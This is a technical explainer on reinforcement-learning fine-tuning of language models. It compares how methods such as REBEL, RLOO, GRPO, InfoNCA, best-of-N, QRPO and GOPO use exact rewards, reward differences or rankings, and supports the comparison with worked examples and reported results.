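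The figure of 10^40 applies to a learner that has to reach the target in one step, using only samples from the original reference policy. Training in rounds takes far fewer samples. Matrenok and colleagues show that N rounds at a given beta, each starting from the previous round's policy, lead to the same target as a single round at beta/N, so ten rounds at a beta of 1 reach the target for a beta of 0.1. If the rewards are normally distributed with σ = 1, their spread stays the same from round to round, and about 170 samples per prompt would be enough each time for a 10% error in Z. However, each round needs new samples and new scores, and any misfit in one round carries over to the next.

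### When exact values become differences

Subtracting a group's average removes the level of the rewards. For k responses to the same prompt,

ri − average reward = average over j of (ri − rj)

Rewards of 0, 1 and 3 become −1.33, −0.33 and 1.67, and so do rewards of 10, 11 and 13. The Kimi method receives exact values but uses only the differences between them. The direct estimate has the same property, since

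ri − beta × log[ average over j of exp(rj/beta) ] = −beta × log[ average over j of exp( (rj − ri)/beta ) ]

Richemond and colleagues reach the same result starting from DRO. If V takes its optimal value for the current policy, the loss becomes half the within-prompt variance of r − beta × log(π/ref). This variance depends only on how the quantity differs between responses, and estimating it requires at least two. With two responses, the loss reduces to a comparison of their rewards.

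This was inevitable because the target policy depends only on reward differences. The reward's absolute level is useful when a learner has only one response to a prompt and must get its baseline from elsewhere. DRO gets it from other prompts, which works only if their rewards share a common zero. If the zero varied between prompts, V would have to predict it from each prompt's text.

### Sampling from the target without training

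Exact values also make it possible to draw responses from the target policy without training a network or knowing Z(x). The technique is rejection sampling, and it needs a number M that no reward exceeds. The sampler draws a response y from the reference policy and accepts it with probability

exp( [r(x,y) − M] / beta )

If it rejects the response, it draws another. The chance of drawing y and then accepting it is ref(y|x) × exp(r(x,y)/beta) × exp(−M/beta). The last factor is the same for every response, so the accepted responses follow the target policy exactly.

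With M at 3 in the example, the sampler accepts A 5% of the time, B 14% and C always. It accepts 27% of draws overall, or about one in four. In general the acceptance rate is Z(x) × exp(−M/beta), so it falls exponentially as the bound M gets looser. With M at 5, the sampler would need about 28 draws for each accepted response.

A bound that is too low gives the wrong policy. If the sampler assumed that no reward exceeded 1, it would accept B and C equally often, since an acceptance probability can't exceed 1. The accepted responses would then have probabilities of 0.27, 0.44 and 0.29, with B ahead of C. Test suites provide a safe bound because no program can pass more than all of its tests. A learned reward model may have no known maximum, and normally distributed rewards have no maximum.

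Rejection sampling is practical when good responses are fairly common. With right-or-wrong rewards and beta at 0.1, the sampler accepts every right answer and about one in 22,000 wrong answers, so it needs roughly 1/p draws for each accepted response, where p is the probability that the reference policy answers correctly. If the reference policy almost never succeeds, this is no better than sampling until a right answer turns up by chance.

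### What levels allow that differences do not

The acceptance rule applies to each response separately, so someone who knows only reward differences could not use it on a single draw. They would also have trouble with several ordinary decisions in training and use.

A programmer who asks a model for code can stop as soon as one program passes every test. If she knew only the differences between the attempts' scores, for example that the fourth passed 30 percentage points more of the tests than the first, she could pick the best attempt so far but could not tell whether to keep trying. She also could not enforce a rule such as releasing only programs that pass at least 90% of the tests.

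Reward differences within a group are also zero whether all its answers are right or all are wrong. If V(x) is 0.4, a method that subtracts it from each reward weights each answer in training by 0.6 when all are right and by −0.4 when all are wrong. Subtracting the group's average reward instead gives each answer a weight of zero in both cases.

Both responses in a pair can be much better than what the model writes now. Matrenok and colleagues point out that a method based on the difference between them can then lower the probability of the weaker one, even though the model would improve by writing either. Pointwise regression raises the probability of both if both are above the threshold.

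Reward differences can give exact reward values if the reward of one response to each prompt is known. For example, if a program's reward is the fraction of tests it passes, an empty program that passes none has a reward of zero, so the difference between another program's reward and the empty program's is the other program's pass rate.

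## Learning from reward differences

Pointwise regression requires a value for beta × log Z(x), which is hard to estimate but is the same for every response to a prompt. Subtracting the regression equations for two responses to the same prompt removes this term, so the learner needs only the difference between their rewards. Policy-gradient methods also use only reward differences and do not need the term.

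### How the partition function cancels

For two responses y and y′ to the same prompt, the formula for the target policy gives

r(x,y) = beta × log[ target(y|x) / ref(y|x) ] + beta × log Z(x)

r(x,y′) = beta × log[ target(y′|x) / ref(y′|x) ] + beta × log Z(x)

The last term is the same in both lines, so subtracting the second from the first leaves

r(x,y) − r(x,y′) = beta × { log[ target(y|x) / ref(y|x) ] − log[ target(y′|x) / ref(y′|x) ] }

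In the example with rewards of 0, 1 and 3 and beta set to 1, the logarithms on the right are −1.67 for A, −0.67 for B and 1.33 for C. They rise by 1 from A to B and by 2 from B to C, as the rewards do.

Conversely, if a policy satisfies the equation for every pair of responses, then log(π/ref) equals r/beta plus a term c(x) that is the same for every response. The policy is therefore proportional to ref × exp(r/beta). Its probabilities must add up to one, so c(x) must be −log Z(x). The learner never has to calculate Z(x), because a language model's probabilities add up to one by construction.

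### REBEL

Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, turn this equation into a training method. In each round, the learner draws one response, y, from the current policy π_t and another, y′, from a base distribution, and scores both. The base distribution can be a fixed set of stored answers or the current policy again. The learner then trains a new policy π to minimise the average of

{ r(x,y) − r(x,y′) − beta × ( log[ π(y|x) / π_t(y|x) ] − log[ π(y′|x) / π_t(y′|x) ] ) }²

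The result becomes the current policy for the next round, which starts with new responses.

If the error is zero for every pair, the new policy is proportional to π_t × exp(r/beta). This update is a form of mirror descent, an optimisation method that here multiplies each probability by exp(r/beta) and then rescales them to sum to 1. In the example with beta at 1, the expected reward rises from 0.9 to 2.41 after one round and 2.93 after two. With exact updates, no round makes the policy worse, and the shortfall from the best possible expected reward shrinks in proportion to 1/T after T rounds.

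Each round penalises drift from the previous policy, not the original one. As with other training in rounds, the effective beta therefore falls each time, and C's probability keeps rising towards one if training continues. Gao and colleagues prefer this to penalising drift from a fixed starting point because it lets them prove steady improvement. A developer who wants the target for a particular beta has to choose the number of rounds to match.

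REBEL is also related to the natural policy gradient, a method from 2001. An ordinary gradient step limits how far the network's weights move, but a small change in the weights can alter the probabilities a lot or hardly at all. The natural policy gradient limits the change in the probabilities instead. It uses the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the probabilities are to the weights. This matrix is far too large to invert for a network with billions of weights. Gao and colleagues show that if they replace the logarithms in their loss with linear approximations, solving the resulting least-squares problem gives a natural policy gradient step. In practice they minimise the original loss by ordinary gradient descent, so they don't need the matrix.

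No real regression has zero error on every possible text. Gao and colleagues therefore prove a second guarantee that requires only a small average squared error, ε, on the kind of pairs used in training. For any comparison policy, at least one policy from the T rounds falls short of its expected reward by at most a constant times

√(1/T) + √(C × ε)

Here C is the coverage coefficient, the largest ratio of a response's probability under the comparison policy to its probability under the base distribution. If the comparison policy always gives the same answer, and the base distribution gives that answer 20% of the time, C is 5. If the base distribution gives it once in a million draws, C is a million, and the regression error has to be 200,000 times smaller for the same guarantee.

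The main experiments in the 2024 paper trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, using a learned reward model. GPT-4 compared the summaries with ones written by people. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method that was standard at the time, trains a second network to predict rewards and clips large updates. Iterative DPO used the same procedure as REBEL but learned only from which response in each pair scored higher.

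| Method | Win rate, 1.4 billion parameters | Win rate, 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 24.9% | 28.2% |
| Iterative DPO | 47.2% | 63.1% |
| PPO | 51.7% | 67.4% |
| REBEL | 55.1% | 70.2% |

REBEL moved somewhat further from the starting model than the other two methods, which may explain part of its lead. With 6.9 billion parameters, its lead over PPO shrank to 0.5 percentage points (78.1% against 77.6%), though the PPO figure came from another research group.

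Gao and colleagues also used REBEL to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on the best and worst of five responses to each prompt. After one round, the model's length-corrected score on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2.0 was 48.3%, compared with 44.9% for DPO trained on the same data. A second round raised REBEL's score to 50.0% but lowered its score on another chat benchmark, Arena Hard, from 34.5 to 30.4. They suspect that overfitting caused the drop. When they trained an image generator to produce more attractive pictures, REBEL improved faster than PPO at first and ended at about the same level.

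In later work, Matrenok and colleagues run REBEL's regression for a single round with a fixed reference policy, so that the policy can be trained on stored responses. They use this version as a baseline for their own method. A*-PO, which REBEL co-developer Brantley later worked on, keeps the regression but replaces the second response with a threshold estimated before training.

### Why policy gradients need only differences

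A policy-gradient method estimates how the expected reward would change if each weight in the network changed slightly. It uses the identity

gradient of expected reward = average of r(x,y) × ∇log π(y|x), with y drawn from π

where ∇log π(y|x), the score function, is the direction in which the weights should move to make y more probable. Now subtract a baseline b(x) from every reward. This changes the average by −b(x) times the average score function, which is

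sum over y of π(y|x) × ∇log π(y|x) = sum over y of ∇π(y|x) = ∇1 = 0

because the probabilities always add up to one. The expected gradient is therefore the same for any baseline, and a constant added to all of a prompt's rewards has no effect on it.

The baseline does affect the noise. Suppose a policy has one adjustable number for each of A, B and C, and its probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of these numbers. At the reference policy, the score function for C's number is 0.8 if the learner draws C and −0.2 if it draws A or B. The table shows what each draw contributes to the gradient.

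| Rewards of A, B, C | A | B | C | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 3 | 0 | −0.2 | 2.4 | 0.42 | 0.99 |
| 10, 11, 13 | −2.0 | −2.2 | 10.4 | 0.42 | 4.99 |
| −0.9, 0.1, 2.1 (mean subtracted) | 0.18 | −0.02 | 1.68 | 0.42 | 0.64 |

All three sets of rewards give the same average, but the second needs about 60 times as many samples as the third for the same precision.

The penalty fits into the same scheme. *Aligning to What?* (2025) writes out the usual version, in which the learner replaces each reward with

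R(x,y) = r(x,y) − beta × log[ π(y|x) / ref(y|x) ]

At the target policy, the penalised reward R equals beta × log Z(x) for every response, which is 1.67 for A, B and C in the example. The differences between the penalised rewards are therefore all zero, so the expected gradient is zero and training can stop at the target without computing Z(x).

The best simple baseline is close to the average reward for the prompt, which the learner has to estimate. If it draws k responses, it can use the average reward of the other k − 1 as the baseline for each one. The advantage, the signed weight that the method gives to response i, is then

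advantage of i = ri − [1/(k − 1)] × sum over j ≠ i of rj = [1/(k − 1)] × sum over j ≠ i of (ri − rj)

This method is called REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO). It dates from 2019, and Ahmadian and colleagues applied it to language models in *Back to Basics* (2024). RLOO leaves out the response's own reward because the proof above requires a baseline that does not depend on that response, as Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), explains.

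Using the average of the whole group is a small mistake with a simple effect. The other responses' rewards add up to k × mean − ri, and substituting this into the formula gives

advantage of i = [k/(k − 1)] × (ri − mean)

If A, B and C are each sampled once, their leave-one-out advantages are −2, −0.5 and 2.5. Subtracting the group mean instead gives −1.33, −0.33 and 1.67, which are two thirds of those values. When the number of responses per prompt is fixed, the choice of mean only changes the step size.

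RLOO with two responses weights them by r − r′ and r′ − r. The first gradient step on the REBEL loss has the same direction. After that step, REBEL widens the gap between the pair's log-probabilities until it matches the reward gap, whereas RLOO moves on to new samples.

### How GRPO discards the scale

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, also compares each response with its group's average. It then divides by the group's standard deviation, as the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) sets out:

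advantage of i = (ri − mean) / standard deviation

Adding a constant to the rewards changes neither the deviations nor the standard deviation. Multiplying the rewards by a positive number multiplies both by that number, so their ratio stays the same.

With two responses, dividing by the standard deviation preserves only their order. If their rewards differ by d, each lies d/2 from the mean, and the standard deviation is also d/2. The advantages are therefore +1 and −1, whether one program passes 1% more of the tests than the other or 100% more. Some implementations use the sample standard deviation, which gives ±0.71, and most add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. *OR Else* (2026) notes that such conventions affect the estimate.

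In larger groups, the advantages preserve the relative sizes of the gaps between rewards and lose only their overall scale. For example, A, B and C have advantages of −1.07, −0.27 and 1.34 when their rewards are 0, 1 and 3, but −1.40, 0.51 and 0.89 when their rewards are 0, 1 and 1.2. *GOPO* (Choi, Saha and colleagues, 2026) also discards the relative sizes, by replacing the advantages with evenly spaced ranks.

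GRPO divides each group's advantages by the standard deviation of that group's rewards, so the scaling varies from prompt to prompt. For right-or-wrong rewards with success rate p, the standard deviation is √[p(1 − p)]. Dividing by it doubles the advantages for a problem that the model solves half the time and multiplies them by about ten for one that it solves 1% of the time. The same tenfold increase applies to problems that the model solves 99% of the time, so a developer who wants more emphasis on hard problems also gets it on easy ones.

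Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, work out which policy the method settles on. They look for a stationary policy, one that a further round of training would leave as it is, and ignore clipping, which has no effect when the steps are small. Such a policy satisfies

π(y|x) = ref(y|x) / (1 − a(x,y)/beta)

where a(x,y) is the expected advantage of y minus the average over the policy's own responses. The standard target multiplies the reference probability by an exponential of the reward. Here the factor is 1/(1 − a/beta), which grows without limit as a approaches beta.

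The change from an exponential comes from the penalty. For each sampled response, GRPO charges

ref(y|x)/π(y|x) − log[ ref(y|x)/π(y|x) ] − 1

When responses are sampled from the current policy, the average of this term is the KL divergence in the standard objective, KL(π ‖ ref). But training differentiates the term with the samples held fixed, so its average gradient is that of the reverse divergence, KL(ref ‖ π). Vojnovic and Yun say it is unclear whether DeepSeek intended this.

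They solve the equation for questions with only two possible answers. Suppose that the reference policy gives the better answer 10% of the time and that beta is 0.04, the default that Vojnovic and Yun found in a widely used software library. Their formulas and the standard target give these probabilities for the better answer:

| Reward gap | Standard target | GRPO, groups of two | GRPO, very large groups |
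|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 12% | 96% | 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 58% | 96% | 99.9% |
| 1 | 100% | 96% | 99.9% |

When only two rewards are possible, the size of the gap between them makes no difference to GRPO, even in large groups, because there is no other gap to compare it with. Large groups push the policy further because the standard deviation of the rewards shrinks as one answer comes to dominate, which weakens the penalty relative to the reward. With three or more different rewards, the relative sizes of the gaps do affect GRPO in large groups.

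In this case, a better answer gets at least 96% of the probability even if the reference policy almost never gives it. With a reference probability of one in a trillion and a gap of 1, the standard target would give it only about 7%. In practice, GRPO would not find such an answer, because it learns only from responses that the policy produces.

Vojnovic and Yun show that restoring the standard target requires both dropping the division by the standard deviation and correcting the derivative of the penalty. Correcting only the derivative can leave large-group GRPO with two equally good solutions. According to Lambert's textbook, many developers who train models to reason now leave out the penalty. Without the penalty, the scale doesn't affect the best policy for each prompt, but it still affects how much each prompt influences training and what a network with limited capacity learns.

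### Classifying responses by their rewards

REBEL compares two responses at a time, but the same cancellation works for a whole group. In their method InfoNCA, Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, imagine K responses, of which one comes from the target policy and the rest from the reference policy. The probability that response i is the odd one out is proportional to target(yi|x) times the reference probabilities of all the others. This equals exp(ri/beta)/Z(x) times the product of all K reference probabilities. Both Z(x) and the product are the same for every i, so

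probability that i came from the target = exp(ri/beta) / [ sum over j of exp(rj/beta) ]

This formula is called a softmax. Adding the same constant to all the rewards multiplies the top and bottom by the same factor, so the weights don't change. With beta at 1, A, B and C get weights of 0.04, 0.11 and 0.84, whether their rewards are 0, 1 and 3 or 10, 11 and 13.

The model's weights are a softmax of log(π/ref), and training reduces the cross-entropy between them and the reward weights. With unlimited data, the two sets of weights match when log(π/ref) equals r/beta plus a constant for the prompt, which again gives the target policy. As beta goes to zero in the reward weights, all the weight moves to the best response, and with two responses the loss becomes the DPO loss.

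Chen and colleagues tested InfoNCA on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with four scored responses per prompt. The trained model scored 7.63 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a conversation test, against 7.34 for DPO trained on one pair per prompt and 7.38 for DPO trained on all six. The extra pairs made little difference to DPO, which suggests that the scores themselves were useful, although these are single results on one small benchmark.

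### Sampling with reward gaps

Reward differences are also enough to sample from the target policy without training. The rejection sampler in the previous section needs an upper bound on the reward. The Metropolis–Hastings algorithm avoids this by comparing each new response with the last one it kept. In its simplest form, the sampler draws a response y′ from the reference policy and moves from the current response y to y′ with probability

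min{ 1, exp( [r(x,y′) − r(x,y)] / beta ) }

Otherwise it stays at y and counts it again. It always accepts an improvement and sometimes accepts a worse response.

The rule works because, once the sampler has reached the target distribution, moves between any two responses are equally likely in each direction. In the example, the sampler is at A with probability 0.094, draws C with probability 0.2 and always accepts, so it moves from A to C with probability 0.019. It is at C with probability 0.753, draws A with probability 0.5 and accepts with probability exp(−3), or 0.05, so it moves from C to A with probability 0.019 as well. Because these moves balance, the probabilities of A and C don't change. Z(x) appears in both target probabilities, so it cancels in their ratio.

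*Sample, Don't Search* (Faria and Smith, 2025) applies a version of this to language models. Its sampler cuts the current response at a random point, has the model rewrite everything after it, and accepts or rejects the result based on the difference in reward, with a correction for length. The model only has to be able to continue a given text, so the method could work with models whose weights are private. In tests with learned reward models, accuracy kept improving as the sampler used more computation on each question, whereas choosing the highest-scoring of many samples eventually made the answers worse.

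The drawback is that successive responses resemble each other, and the sampler approaches the target only gradually. If it starts from a poor opening sentence, it has to cut near the beginning to replace it. It must also repeat the process for every prompt, while a trained policy answers at once.

### What comparisons within a prompt cost

All the training methods in this section need at least two responses to each prompt, so they cannot use logs with only one response per prompt. Generating the extra responses also takes time. In the summarisation experiments, RLOO needed four responses per prompt to match REBEL with two, so it was slower and used more memory.

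A pair can also give a misleading signal. As noted earlier, training on the difference between two good responses can lower the probability of the weaker one, while the first training step on two bad responses raises the probability of the less bad one.

With fresh samples from the current policy, these errors average out. If a model's programs usually pass about 20% of their tests, a program that passes 90% will usually be compared with one that passes about 20%. Its average advantage is then about 0.7, which is what the correct baseline would give. Individual updates are still noisy, though larger groups reduce the noise. With stored pairs, each program keeps the same partner, so no later comparison can correct the first one.

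Stored pairs can also let the probabilities of both responses fall. Suppose that the data compare only A with B. The difference of 1 fixes the ratio of their probabilities at 1.63 to 1 in favour of B, but not how much probability they have in total. The following three policies all have a regression error of zero:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy, for comparison | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
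| C unchanged | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| C at one half | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| Target when C's reward is 3 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.75 |

In the last row, A and B have both lost probability, as they should, because C is better. If C's reward were −5, the target would be 0.38, 0.62 and 0.001, but the data on A and B would be the same. A fall in both probabilities is harmful when the probability moves to worse responses, and we can't tell whether it has by comparing A with B.

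A language model shares its weights between responses, so lowering the probability of A can also lower that of B if the two share much of their text. If the network could adjust each response separately, gradient descent on this pair, starting from the reference policy, would raise the probability of B and leave that of C roughly unchanged. Chen and colleagues observe falling probabilities with both InfoNCA and DPO, even for the preferred response. Matrenok and colleagues cite work that links this pattern to unstable training and to probability shifting towards responses unlike any in the data.

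Chen and colleagues propose NCA, a variant that fixes the level of the learned rewards as well as the gaps between them. It predicts, for each response separately, whether the response came from the target or the reference policy. The correct prediction depends on r/beta − log Z(x), so the learner cannot match it by lowering the probabilities of all the responses together. In their experiments, NCA stopped the preferred response from losing probability and did better than DPO on mathematics and code. However, it has to estimate Z(x) from the responses in the group, so rare high rewards are a problem again.

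Fresh sampling deals with the cause more directly. If the policy drifts towards C, it starts to produce C, and the next round of training compares C with other responses and corrects its probability. For this reason, REBEL draws at least one response in each pair from the current policy.

A learner does not have to compare every pair of responses, because reward differences add up. If B's reward is 1 higher than A's and C's is 2 higher than B's, then C's is 3 higher than A's, so k responses need only k − 1 comparisons, provided that these link them all. Stored data can easily lack these links. If one dataset compares human answers only with each other and a second does the same for a model's answers, the learner cannot determine how much total probability to give the human answers, however large the datasets are. Measuring the reward difference between one answer from each set would supply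 the missing link for that prompt.

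## Learning from rankings alone

A learner that knows only the ranking of the responses to a prompt can't reach the target policy of the earlier sections, because that policy depends on the sizes of the reward gaps. It can instead aim for a policy that depends only on the ranking. The result then stays the same when any increasing function is applied to the rewards, even a different function for each prompt.

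### Best-of-N

The simplest method is best-of-N, which draws N responses from the reference policy and returns the highest-ranked one. It needs no training, and a person can do the ranking just by picking a favourite.

Its output follows a short formula if no two responses tie. Let F(y) be the quantile of response y, the share of the reference policy's responses that score no higher than y. Best-of-N returns y if one of the N draws is y and the other N − 1 rank below it. Any of the N draws could be the one that produces y, and each of the others ranks below y with probability F(y), so

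best-of-N(y|x) = N × F(y)^(N−1) × ref(y|x)

The factor F^(N−1) equals exp((N − 1) × log F). This gives the formula for the target policy, with log F as the reward, beta equal to 1/(N − 1) and Z equal to 1/N. Best-of-N therefore solves the KL-regularised objective exactly, but with the logarithm of the quantile in place of the original reward.

The quantiles of the reference policy's responses spread evenly between 0 and 1, since by definition a tenth of the responses lie in the bottom tenth. Under best-of-N, a quantile t has density N × t^(N−1), and the average of log t is −1/N. The KL divergence from the reference policy is the average of log(N × t^(N−1)), which comes to

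log N − (N − 1)/N

Best-of-N beats a new response from the reference policy with probability N/(N + 1), because each of the N + 1 responses is equally likely to be the best and best-of-N loses only when the new one is. For N = 4, the win rate is 80% and the divergence from the reference policy is 0.64.

| N | Equivalent beta | KL divergence | Win rate over the reference policy | Average reward | Highest average reward at this divergence |
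|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.19 | 67% | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.64 | 80% | 1.03 | 1.13 |
| 16 | 0.07 | 1.84 | 94% | 1.77 | 1.92 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 3.62 | 99% | 2.51 | 2.69 |

The last two columns assume that the rewards follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Under this assumption, a learner that knew the exact rewards could reach the averages in the final column, and best-of-N reaches more than 90% of those averages.

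Best-of-N does much worse when a few responses are far better than the rest. If one response in a hundred has a reward of 10 and the others have rewards between 0 and 1, best-of-4 returns the best response about 4% of the time, whereas the standard target with beta at 1 gives it at least 98% of the probability. Best-of-4 would return that response just as often if its reward were only 1.1.

In the example with A, B and C, best-of-2 returns A only if both draws are A, which has probability 0.25. It returns A or B if neither draw is C, which has probability 0.64. The probabilities of A, B and C are therefore 0.25, 0.39 and 0.36. For rewards of 0, 1 and 1.2, this happens to be close to the standard target with beta at 1, which was 0.25, 0.41 and 0.34. For rewards of 0, 1 and 3, the standard target was 0.09, 0.15 and 0.75, which is far from best-of-2. With a third draw, C becomes more likely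 than B, at 0.49 to 0.39, whether its reward is 0.2 or 2 higher than B's. Identical draws tie here, so the divergence of best-of-2 is only 0.14, below the 0.19 in the table.

### Training a model to imitate best-of-N

Best-of-N requires generating N responses for every answer a user sees. A developer can avoid this by training a model to write the winning responses directly.

The most direct way to learn from rankings alone is to run best-of-N on many prompts and fine-tune the model on the winners. With unlimited data, the model would match the best-of-N policy, but each training example requires N draws. A simpler filter keeps every response above some quantile. Matrenok and colleagues note that a 2023 method called ReST did this. A model that perfectly imitated the top 40% of responses would beat the reference policy 80% of the time, the same as best-of-4, but its KL divergence from that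 policy would be log 2.5, or 0.92, instead of 0.64. The divergence is larger because the filter entirely removes even responses just below the cut-off and treats all those above it alike.

Another approach is to reduce the divergence between the trained policy and the best-of-N policy. Substituting the formula for best-of-N gives

KL(π ‖ best-of-N) = KL(π ‖ ref) − (N − 1) × average of log F − log N

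where the average is over the trained policy's own responses. Minimising this is the same as maximising the average of log F with a KL penalty of weight 1/(N − 1). Two methods published in 2025, BOND and vBoN, use this connection between best-of-N and the logarithm of the quantile. BOND combines this divergence with the one in the opposite direction, KL(best-of-N ‖ π), which is what fine-tuning on winners reduces.

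Imitation can also be repeated in rounds. Under best-of-N, the probability of a response with a quantile of at most t is t^N. Taking the best of M draws from that policy changes this probability to t^(N×M), so two rounds of imitating best-of-4 lead to best-of-16. Each round needs only four draws per training example.

A response that ranks below every sampled reference response has an estimated quantile of zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Using the quantile itself, rather than its logarithm, avoids this problem.

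### Regression on quantile rewards

In the basic version of their method, Quantile Reward Policy Optimization (QRPO), Matrenok and colleagues use F as the reward. Its distribution is the same for every prompt if there are no ties, so the learner can calculate Z exactly. Averaging exp(t/beta) over values of t spread evenly between 0 and 1 gives

Z = beta × (exp(1/beta) − 1)

for every prompt, whatever the original rewards were. The algorithm then has three steps:

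1. For each prompt, draw n responses from the reference policy and score them.
2. For each training response, which can come from any source, compute the share of those n scores that are no higher than its own. This is the estimate of F.
3. Train the policy to minimise the average of { F − beta × log Z − beta × log[ π(y|x) / ref(y|x) ] }².

Only the second step uses the scores, and it keeps only their order. A judge who could only say whether one response was at least as good as another could therefore replace the scores.

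When beta is 0.1, the threshold beta × log Z is 0.77, so only the top 23% of the reference policy's responses gain probability. Lowering beta to 0.01 reduces this to about the top 5%.

The estimate of F is also noisy, but far less so than a direct estimate of Z. Its standard deviation is √[F(1 − F)/n], at most 0.16 with ten reference responses. Matrenok and colleagues used between one and 20 reference responses. With only one, the estimated quantile is either 0 or 1, so it records only the result of one comparison. They found that one was enough when the training responses came from a stronger model, since most of those responses ranked near the top. When the training responses came from the reference policy, performance kept improving as they added reference responses.

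The average quantile of a policy's responses is the probability that a response from the policy beats one from the reference policy. The basic version of QRPO therefore trains the policy to maximise its win rate over the reference policy, minus the usual penalty for diverging from it. Best-of-N is close to this optimum. For example, best-of-4 has a win rate of 80%, and the highest possible win rate at the same divergence is 80.4%.

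If there are no ties, the target policy diverges from the reference policy by the same amount on every prompt, which is 1.30 when beta is 0.1. The policy would change as much on the earlier "nuclear family" question as on the one about data structures, even though the answers to the "nuclear family" question were almost equally good. With exact values, it would change much less on that question.

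**Ties.** The formula for Z fails when many responses share the same reward. A, B and C have quantiles of 0.5, 0.8 and 1, so with beta at 1

Z = 0.5 × exp(0.5) + 0.3 × exp(0.8) + 0.2 × exp(1) = 2.04

and the target policy is about 0.40, 0.33 and 0.27. The formula gives 1.72. A regression that used this value would aim for probabilities that add up to 1.18.

The error can reverse an update. Suppose that answers are either right or wrong, the reference policy is right 20% of the time, and beta is 0.1. A wrong answer then has a quantile of 0.8. This is below the correct threshold of 0.88 but above the formula's threshold of 0.77, so training would begin by making wrong answers more probable. For rewards with fewer than about ten possible values, Matrenok and colleagues instead estimate how often each value occurs and calculate Z from those frequencies.

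Any response that beats everything the reference policy writes has a quantile of 1, so quantiles can't distinguish between two such responses, however much they differ. As the trained policy improves, more of its responses have a quantile of 1 and the training signal weakens. Matrenok and colleagues suggest training in rounds and replacing the reference policy each time.

A developer can also apply an increasing function f to the quantile, and Z then becomes the average of exp(f(t)/beta) over t from 0 to 1. Choosing f(t) = log t gives best-of-N, and another choice gives the rewards a normal distribution. The gaps between rewards can then differ in size again, but they come from the developer's choice of function and are the same for every prompt, so they don't measure how much better one response is than another.

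The choice of f matters less as beta gets smaller. Almost all the probability then goes to responses with quantiles close to 1, where only the slope of f affects the result. Matrenok and colleagues prove that functions with a finite, non-zero slope at 1 lead to the same policy in this limit, once beta is adjusted for the slope. Both t and log t have a slope of 1 at t = 1, so QRPO with a small beta approximates best-of-N with N = 1/beta + 1. In preliminary tests, the logarithm still gave slightly worse results than the plain quantile. The theory assumes perfect optimisation, which real training does not reach.

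### Evenly spaced advantages

Policy-gradient methods can use ranks as well. GOPO, by Choi and colleagues, has the same structure as GRPO but sets the advantages by rank. In a group of G responses to the same prompt, the best gets +2, the worst gets −2, and the others lie at equal distances in between:

advantage = 2 − 4 × (rank − 1)/(G − 1)

where the best response has rank 1. The advantages of A, B and C are −2, 0 and 2 whether their rewards are 0, 1 and 3 or 0, 1 and 1.2.

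The fraction (rank − 1)/(G − 1) is the share of the other responses that rank higher. Without ties, its average over many groups is 1 minus the response's quantile under the current policy, so the average advantage is 4 times that quantile, minus 2. So GOPO is a policy gradient with a quantile reward. Unlike in QRPO, this quantile is measured against the current policy, so it changes as the policy improves and responses don't all end up at the top of the scale.

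Choi and colleagues designed GOPO for reward models fitted to people's choices. They argue that the scores from such models are more reliable for telling which response is better than for telling how much better it is. If a reward model exaggerates some gaps between scores and shrinks others but gets the order right, GOPO's updates stay the same.

Learning from rankings alone limits the influence of a single extreme reward. For example, if seven of eight responses have rewards of 1 to 7, the ranking is the same whether the best response has a reward of 8 or 100.

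| Reward | GRPO advantage, best reward 8 | GRPO advantage, best reward 100 | GOPO advantage in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.53 | −0.47 | −2.00 |
| 2 | −1.09 | −0.44 | −1.43 |
| 3 | −0.65 | −0.41 | −0.86 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.38 | −0.29 |
| 5 | 0.22 | −0.35 | 0.29 |
| 6 | 0.65 | −0.31 | 0.86 |
| 7 | 1.09 | −0.28 | 1.43 |
| 8 or 100 | 1.53 | 2.64 | 2.00 |

If the reward model gave the score of 100 by mistake, perhaps because of odd formatting, the response with a reward of 7 may be the best in the group. GRPO makes that response less probable and hardly distinguishes between the seven ordinary responses. GOPO makes the response with a reward of 7 more probable, but it also gives the wrongly scored response an advantage of +2, so using ranks reduces the effect of the error without removing it.

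But the score of 100 may also be correct, for example if one program solves the task while the other seven fail in slightly different ways. GRPO then puts almost all the weight on the success, as it should. GOPO pushes up the least bad failure about 70% as hard as the success. The ranking is the same whether the score is correct or not, so a rank-only method can't treat the two cases differently.

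Ranks also magnify small gaps when all the rewards in a group are nearly equal. If eight summaries have rewards between 5.00 and 5.07, GOPO still gives them advantages from −2 to +2. Choi and colleagues present this as a benefit, because it lets the model learn from small but reliable differences. But if the differences are smaller than the reward model's errors, GOPO trains the model on noise as strongly as it would on real differences. GRPO has a similar weakness because it divides by the group's standard deviation, but it preserves the relative sizes of the gaps within a group.

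GOPO's updates are also larger than GRPO's. The mean squared advantage is 1 for GRPO and 4(G + 1)/[3(G − 1)] for GOPO, or 1.71 with eight responses. Choi and colleagues prove that the noise in the gradient grows in the same proportion, and link the larger gradients to the faster rise in KL divergence they see in training. Comparing the two methods at equal learning rates therefore doesn't isolate the effect of using ranks.

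### Splitting a grade into thresholds

Using ranks doesn't help when the grader puts the answers in the wrong order. In *ODRPO*, Patel, Wang and Dhillon (2026) measured how consistently a language model orders answers when it grades them from 1 to 10. They took 1,000 prompts with eight answers each and had the model grade every answer 16 times. They measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 if all 16 rounds give the same order and close to 0 if the orders are unrelated. The median was 0.61, which corresponds to an average rank correlation of about 0.59 between two rounds. They regard a W of 0.9 as necessary for stable training.

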